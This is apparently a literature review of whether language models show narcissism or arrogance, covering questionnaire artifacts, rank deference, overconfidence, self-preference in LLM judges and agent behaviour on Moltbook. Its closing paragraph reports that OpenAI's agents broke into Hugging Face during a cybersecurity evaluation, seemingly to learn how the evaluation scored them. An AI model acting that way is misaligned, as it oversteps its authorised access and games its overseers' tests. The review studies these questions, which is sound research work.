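Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) provide the strongest evidence against reading questionnaire scores as traits. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, they tested 56 models on 29 scales and tasks for personality and risk-taking. None measured narcissism, but the measurement problem the researchers found could affect any questionnaire.

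Suppose that θ is how much of a trait someone has, on a scale from 1 to 5, and *b* is a habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the statement. Apart from random variation, the answers will be

normal statement: θ + *b*

reversed statement: 6 − θ + *b*

If people differ mainly in the trait being measured (θ), those who give high numbers to the normal statements will give low numbers to the reversed ones. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was −.82 among 20,993 people, as expected, but +.68 among the models. Models that gave higher numbers than others to statements about worrying a lot also tended to give higher numbers to statements about staying calm. Five models gave the same number to every statement in the inventory.

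Meyer and colleagues calculate the share of the differences due to *b* as (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, the share is 9% in people and 84% in models. Across five personality traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the habit isn't simply a tendency to agree with the user.

By the same formula, this habit would add (6*b* − 3*b*) / 9 = *b*/3 to the SD3 narcissism score, because six of the nine statements are normal and three are reversed. A model with a neutral self-description (θ = 3) that answered everything one point too high would score 3.33, almost exactly what GPT-3.5 scored. A model could therefore easily look slightly narcissistic without describing itself that way. This can't be the whole explanation for the early results, though, because the same habit should have raised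 GPT-4's psychopathy score, which was only 1.85.

Small changes to the prompt also affect the answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave SD3 and a Big Five questionnaire to 13 small models with up to 14 billion parameters each. They assigned personas to the models and varied the prompt in ways that should make no difference, such as replacing the options 1–5 with A–E. On SD3, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.52 to 1.06 steps on the answer scale, depending on the model. In most models, the instruction and the option labels affected the answers more than the wording of the statement did. Twelve of the 13 models were less stable on SD3 than on the Big Five.

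Large models may not be equally sensitive, and averaging over many prompts, as Li and colleagues did with option orders, removes some of the problem. But a study with one fixed prompt could easily report a half-point difference that would disappear with different labels.

A chatbot's score might be stable and still not measure narcissism. Psychologists checked these scales by comparing people's answers with other facts about those people, and many of the statements assume a human life. For example, a chatbot has never been to a party, so we can't know what it would mean if it agreed that parties are dull without it.

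There is evidence that some of these tests work as intended. *MindShift* (2025) gave models descriptions meant to raise or lower their scores on the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire. Large models' scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time, and the test's own checks for inconsistent answers identified models whose results couldn't be trusted. This shows that a model can understand a trait well enough to act it out, but it's weaker evidence that an unprompted score reveals a trait the model already has.

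TRAIT is a better reply because it uses many more questions, and its creators found that rewording the prompt made little difference. But a consistent test can still fail to measure what it is meant to. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used both direct statements and scenarios to test for the same tendencies, such as flattery and excessive caution. The two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −.07), so at least one format must have failed to measure what Contreras intended, though it isn't clear from this result which one.

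### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Contreras mainly wanted to know whether models behave as they describe themselves. In case questionnaires made for humans were the problem, he wrote 300 questions about the behaviour of language models. Each model answered every question 30 times. He then collected 2,500 ordinary replies from the models and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

The models described themselves very consistently, but their self-descriptions had an average correlation of only .09 with the human ratings. The correlation was .10 for boldness, which covers being original, confident and opinionated and is probably the scale closest to arrogance. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Only wordiness matched reasonably well, with a correlation of .40, but that estimate was too uncertain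 to rule out zero. The human ratings were noisy but reliable enough that a strong connection would have shown up.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that language models' answers to human personality tests, even when stable, don't consistently predict what the models do in other tasks. One possible reason is that the questions are too general. Someone who calls himself outgoing may still stay home on a particular Friday, so psychologists often predict his behavior better by asking what he intends to do that evening.

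Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this idea on 11 models. Before a card game that measured risk-taking, for example, they asked each model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully. Specific questions like this predicted behaviour on tasks about risk, honesty and sycophancy with an average correlation of .40, about as well as they do in people, while the Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing.

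However, this connection appeared within a single conversation, where the model's earlier answers were still part of the text it was continuing. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the connection disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty. Asking the questions may therefore have changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. A model whose answers indicate that it won't give in to a user may act that way for the rest of that conversation but give in during the next one.

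None of these experiments tested whether a model's narcissism score predicts how willing it is to give something up for admiration. Given the results for other traits, a general questionnaire probably would not predict it well.

### Whether narcissism scores rise with capability

If intelligence made machines vain, stronger models from one company might score higher on narcissism than weaker ones given the same test. The GPT series in the study by Li and colleagues comes closest to allowing that comparison. Narcissism scores rose from 3.02 in GPT-3 to 3.49 in InstructGPT, then fell to 3.34 in GPT-3.5 and were 3.37 in GPT-4. The only large rise came when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, and GPT-4 scored lower than InstructGPT despite being much more capable.

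In the data from Fitz and colleagues, the larger of two Llama 3 models reported more narcissism than the smaller one, as the theory predicts. But this is a difference of a third of a point between two models, and small changes to a prompt can move answers by more than that. Schwager and colleagues tested several sizes of model from each of four families on SD3, but they compared the stability of the answers, not the level of narcissism.

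There is no good evidence that narcissism scores climb steadily with capability, but there is too little data to rule it out. Nobody seems to have published scores for a recent family of models that differ only in size, from tests that use several wordings and equal numbers of normal and reversed statements.

The balance of statements would be especially important in that study. Meyer and colleagues found that the most capable models were less prone to favour high or low numbers regardless of the statement, though still more prone to it than people. If models tended to answer one point too high and this tendency disappeared as they improved, the SD3 score of a model with a neutral self-description would fall from 3.33 to 3.00. The stronger models would then look more modest only because their answers were no longer skewed towards high numbers.

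## How language models act when rank, credit or praise is at stake

Language models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behaviour, so some researchers have studied what models do. They have given models ranks, asked them how sure they are of their answers, had them judge their own writing, and observed them on a social network where AI agents collect votes.

### Deference to assigned rank

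Barkett studied rank in his master's thesis at Columbia University. He adapted a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, in which enlisted members of the Air Force judged whether patterns of rectangles contained more black or more white. They deferred more often to a partner they believed to be an officer, although rank was irrelevant to the task.

In Barkett's version, two language models read the same film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Barkett then told each model its partner's rank, showed it both ratings and let it revise its own. He told both models that accuracy mattered more than consistency. He counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. He ran about 500 trials in each of six conditions, pairing GPT-4.1 nano either with another copy of itself or with the older, weaker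 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| First model and rank | Second model and rank | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-4.1 nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-4.1 nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, senior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, equal | GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, no rank | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no rank | 75.8% | 75.4% |
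| GPT-4.1 nano, junior | GPT-3.5 Turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

When the paired models were identical, the titles alone produced a gap of 35 percentage points. In the mixed pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials, whatever its rank. Barkett concludes that differences in ability outweigh differences in rank.

The table doesn't support that conclusion well, because GPT-4.1 nano deferred to its weaker partner almost as often when their ranks were equal. The mixed pairs may have disagreed more. Two copies of one model probably give matching ratings more often than two different models do, and ratings that already match can't move closer. The junior copy deferred in 59.2% of trials, so the copies in that condition must have disagreed at least that often. If copies of equal rank also disagreed in exactly 59.2% of trials, they deferred in 72% to 74% of their disagreements, close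 to the rate in the mixed pairs. The gap between senior and junior copies doesn't have this problem, since both faced the same disagreements.

Barkett also suggests that the models have an implicit sense of which is more capable, and that a title can't override it. But the introductions he gave them listed credentials and didn't name the partner's model. A simpler explanation seems to be that GPT-3.5 Turbo was less influenced by its title.

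The experiment measures deference to an assigned rank, not a wish for rank. Neither model could win a promotion or lose its title, and a private who obeys a captain may not want to be a captain. Barkett thinks the models were mostly following instructions. In a pilot study that described only credentials, such as a PhD and 18 years of experience, the gap was 6 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = .23). The large gap appeared when he stated whose judgement should take precedence, so a senior model that kept its own rating was doing roughly what he had asked.

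To test for a desire for rank itself, an experimenter could offer a model a senior title that carries no authority and see whether it would accept less reading time in exchange.

Barkett found that the senior title roughly halved how often GPT-4.1 nano gave way to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but didn't make GPT-4.1 nano's first rating more accurate. A company that calls one of its agents the lead expert might therefore find that the agent ignores good corrections, and the other agents' users could reasonably call it arrogant. Barkett tested only two OpenAI models, though, one small and one old, so we can't tell from his results whether more capable models are more sensitive to rank.

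### Overconfidence

A model that is too sure of its answers claims more knowledge than it has, which is part of arrogance. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine.

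Its estimates were still informative. It solved 3 of the 61 problems it had given less than a 70% chance, and 6 of the 26 it had rated higher. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate 71% of the time (counting ties as half).

Part of the overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates were right on average but each contained some random error, the problems it put above 50% would include many whose chances it had overestimated, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof, as when it gave itself a 90% chance on a problem that came down to inequalities it couldn't prove. Human mathematicians also make this mistake, which is as much about the mathematics as about one's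 own ability.

On easier questions, some recent models are about as well calibrated as a person, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored each answer by

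(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure loses 0.01 points if right and 0.81 if wrong. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an average of 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

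Within each generation, the larger model was better calibrated, so overconfidence generally fell as capability rose, but newer models weren't always better, as Flash-Lite shows. *ConfidenceBench* also asked much easier questions than Khaitan and colleagues did, and good calibration on a quiz may not carry over to research.

Some leading models' stated confidence also means little. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) studied how six of them judged writers' ages. In five, stated confidence gave no useful information about whether the answer was right. The models differed reliably in how confident they were on average, so a confident tone mostly showed which model the user had asked, much as some people sound certain about everything.

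Much of this tone seems to come from the second stage of training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after that stage on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It measured confidence by the probability each model gave each option. The later training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Asking the questions in a chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points. In the smallest Gemma model, the gap grew from 6 points to 42.

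Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which the automated judges used in training gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they were correct. A model trained on such scores will learn to sound sure. This is enough to explain the behaviour in these experiments, so there is no need to suppose that the model wishes to be admired.

### Preference for their own writing

Companies often use language models to compare models' answers, and a model that favours its own looks rather conceited. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models preferred their own summaries, and linked this preference to how well the models recognised their own writing.

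A model may also choose its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this explanation. Two other models scored answers to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. Each of 20 judges saw every pair in both orders, without learning who wrote what. The researchers calculated

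self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times − baseline

The baseline is the share of pairs written by two other models in which the judge chose a given answer both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers (74.1% − 43.4% = 30.7 points). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers (19.3% − 42.2% = −22.9 points). Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero.

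The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues believe it does. It counts each answer in a pair in turn, so it should come out at about half the share of pairs in which the judge was consistent. This corrects for judges that tend to pick whichever answer comes first, but not for a judge that favors bullet points and also writes in them. Such a judge would prefer its own answers because they use bullet points, not because they are its own.

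Some evidence suggests that language models favour their own outputs partly because they recognise them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models acting as judges favoured their own outputs more when they correctly identified them as their own, especially in computer code, and the familiarity of the wording didn't fully explain this. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced the preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, which made a judge's own answers harder to recognise. But when they removed differences in style more completely, the preference came back.

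The most typical examples of a model's writing are probably both the easiest for it to recognise and the closest to what it treats as good writing. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compares this to a person who imitates an author he admires. A model could therefore recognise its own writing and prefer it without the recognition causing the preference, as it would if the model were vain. There is a similar explanation for why the preference returned in Mahbub and Feng's experiment. Once the style is gone, a judge can still assess the content, and one that would have answered "12" will tend to rate "12" as right.

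Models also share tastes with each other. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions. For products, every model chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. But the models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how popular each writer was and how much each judge liked AI writing in general. This difference could easily be chance, although the experiment would probably have missed a real effect of less than about three points.

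*PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares AI judges with human ones in several languages, found that AI judges preferred related models in most of its comparisons, even after subtracting the preferences of unrelated judges. It also found that GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than people did. Such a bias could cause a preference for related models, since a judge that favours long answers will favour its own if it also writes at length.

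An experimenter can separate taste from a wish for credit by keeping the answer the same and changing only who appears to have given it. In a similar experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a possible answer, placed either in the model's own part of the conversation or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On average, models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for their confidence.

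This looks more like conceit than the other results do, because the content didn't change. It is also the opposite of what we'd expect from a model that always flatters its user. But the model hadn't chosen these answers. The researchers tried all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. In human writing, people who have just given an answer usually stand by it, and a network trained to continue text will tend to do the same. In the conversations used to train it as an assistant, the assistant's answers were probably also right more often than the user's suggestions. Imitation and a useful rule of thumb therefore explain the result at least as well as vanity does.

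*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that the preference extended beyond answers. On word-association tasks, models paired positive words with their own names, their makers and their makers' chief executives more than with those of competitors. Vanity could explain this, but so could learning from the makers' publicity, which fits the preference for chief executives somewhat better.

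Self-preference doesn't clearly grow with capability. Yang and colleagues report that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased, but the trend differed between model families. Among the Llama models, self-preference fell from −0.1 points with 3 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) to −6.0 with 8 billion and −15.1 with 70 billion. It also fell slightly between the smaller and larger Gemma models, from 18.1 to 15.2, but rose from 2.4 to 22.6 between two versions of DeepSeek-V3. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two models trained to reason before answering also favoured their own answers, and not necessarily less than ordinary models did.

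### Models that undervalue their own work

Some models are underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often than its stated confidence implied on all four types of question: spatial reasoning, mathematics, recalling words from books, and facts it had no way of knowing. Several other strong models were also underconfident about the unknowable facts. They stated 25% confidence, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, but were right more often than that.

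Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for other models' answers is also large. Its baseline of 42.2% implies that it chose consistently in about 84% of pairs. If it was equally consistent when one of the answers was its own, it chose the other answer in about 65% of pairs and its own in 19%, even though the two had almost the same score.

The judges didn't know which answer was theirs, so their dislike of their own style isn't evidence of humility or excessive self-criticism, just as a liking for it wouldn't be evidence of vanity. Opus 4.6's underconfidence is better evidence, because the model was asked how likely it was to be right. Both models come from Anthropic, whose training may encourage modesty, but two results from different tests are too few to establish that.

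Underconfidence is also a problem. For example, a doctor may waste an afternoon checking a correct answer because the model's stated confidence was only 60%. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a highly capable model must overrate itself, since Opus 4.6 was among the best models in the test.

### Expecting people to play less well

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone else picked at random, the average would be about 50, so the best pick would be 33. If everyone else works that out too, the best pick is 22, and so on. If all players reason perfectly and expect each other to do so, they all pick 0.

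Kim asked 28 models to play against humans, against other AI models, and against "AI models like you", 50 times for each type of opponent. Twenty-one of the models clearly changed their guesses depending on the opponent, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against either type of AI. Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

Guessing 20 against humans is good play. Kim reports that people most often guess between 22 and 33, and two-thirds of that is 15 to 22. Someone who guessed 0 because they expected humans to play rationally would usually lose. The models' low estimate of how well humans play is therefore fairly accurate, at least in this game, so it isn't a sign of arrogance.

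The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is weaker still. On average, models guessed only 1.15 lower against models "like you" than against other AIs, and for 13 of the 21 models the median guess was the same. The words "like you" also make 0 a better guess, whatever a model thinks of its own abilities, because players who reason exactly alike will pick the same number, and 0 is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself.

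This effect seems to grow with capability, since the seven models that didn't show the expected pattern were mostly older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, usually guessed 50 against every opponent, which is a poor guess even against people who pick at random. But the growth is probably in skill at the game, including the ability to predict different opponents. That ability requires the second ingredient of vanity, a model of other minds, but not the third, a concern for what they think.

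Kim warns that models with these beliefs might ignore human advice or dominate decisions. That is possible, since even a correct belief that people often make mistakes could lead a model to disregard their advice. However, the experiment didn't give the models any human advice.

### Votes and followers on Moltbook

In late January 2026, the programmer Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment, follow each other and vote, while humans can watch. Each upvote adds a point to an agent's "karma" and each downvote removes one, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) captured the home page when it had a karma leaderboard and claimed more than 2.8 million agents. If language models had a strong desire for status, Moltbook would be a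 natural place for them to show it.

Some agents sound as though they want status. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the best-connected agents with their profiles. One, named KingMolt, calls itself "The King of Moltbook", and another describes itself as "speedrunning Moltbook karma", which means collecting karma as fast as possible.

The votes suggest much less competition. In *Form Without Function* (2026), 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, although one had 7,858. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% had none. Downvotes came to 0.6% of the number of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes. People who wanted to climb a leaderboard might well vote down their rivals, and most would probably stop commenting if almost nobody voted on their comments. The agents kept commenting, which suggests that votes didn't drive them.

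A few agents nevertheless had most of the followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of .43 between karma and followers, and interpreted karma as a sign of trust among agents. But followers tend to concentrate on a few accounts whenever users mostly see accounts that are already popular. This can happen even if nobody is trying to become popular.

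Humans also steered the agents, though it's hard to say how much. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users "in the interaction loop", which may be true of individual posts, but people influence the agents before the agents post anything. Many agents run on a program called OpenClaw, which stores a name, an avatar and a tone of voice during an agent's first conversation. So a person may have chosen the name KingMolt, or asked for an agent that would choose it.

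Agents' votes can also result from their instructions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the agents' instruction file was a list of tasks: read the 25 newest posts, comment on three, upvote everything they found interesting, and follow any agent they had upvoted several times. An agent would help create a hierarchy of followers just by carrying out these instructions. Other owners may have given their agents much more freedom, or explicitly told them to collect karma.

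Moltbook's records therefore can't show whether any agent wants status. A better experiment would release many copies of one agent, with a neutral name and no instructions about karma, and hide the karma scores from half of them. If the copies that could see their scores changed their posts to raise those scores, they would be seeking status in some sense. To find out whether they wanted status for its own sake, the experimenter would again have to remove any other benefit it brought.

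In a much more serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.
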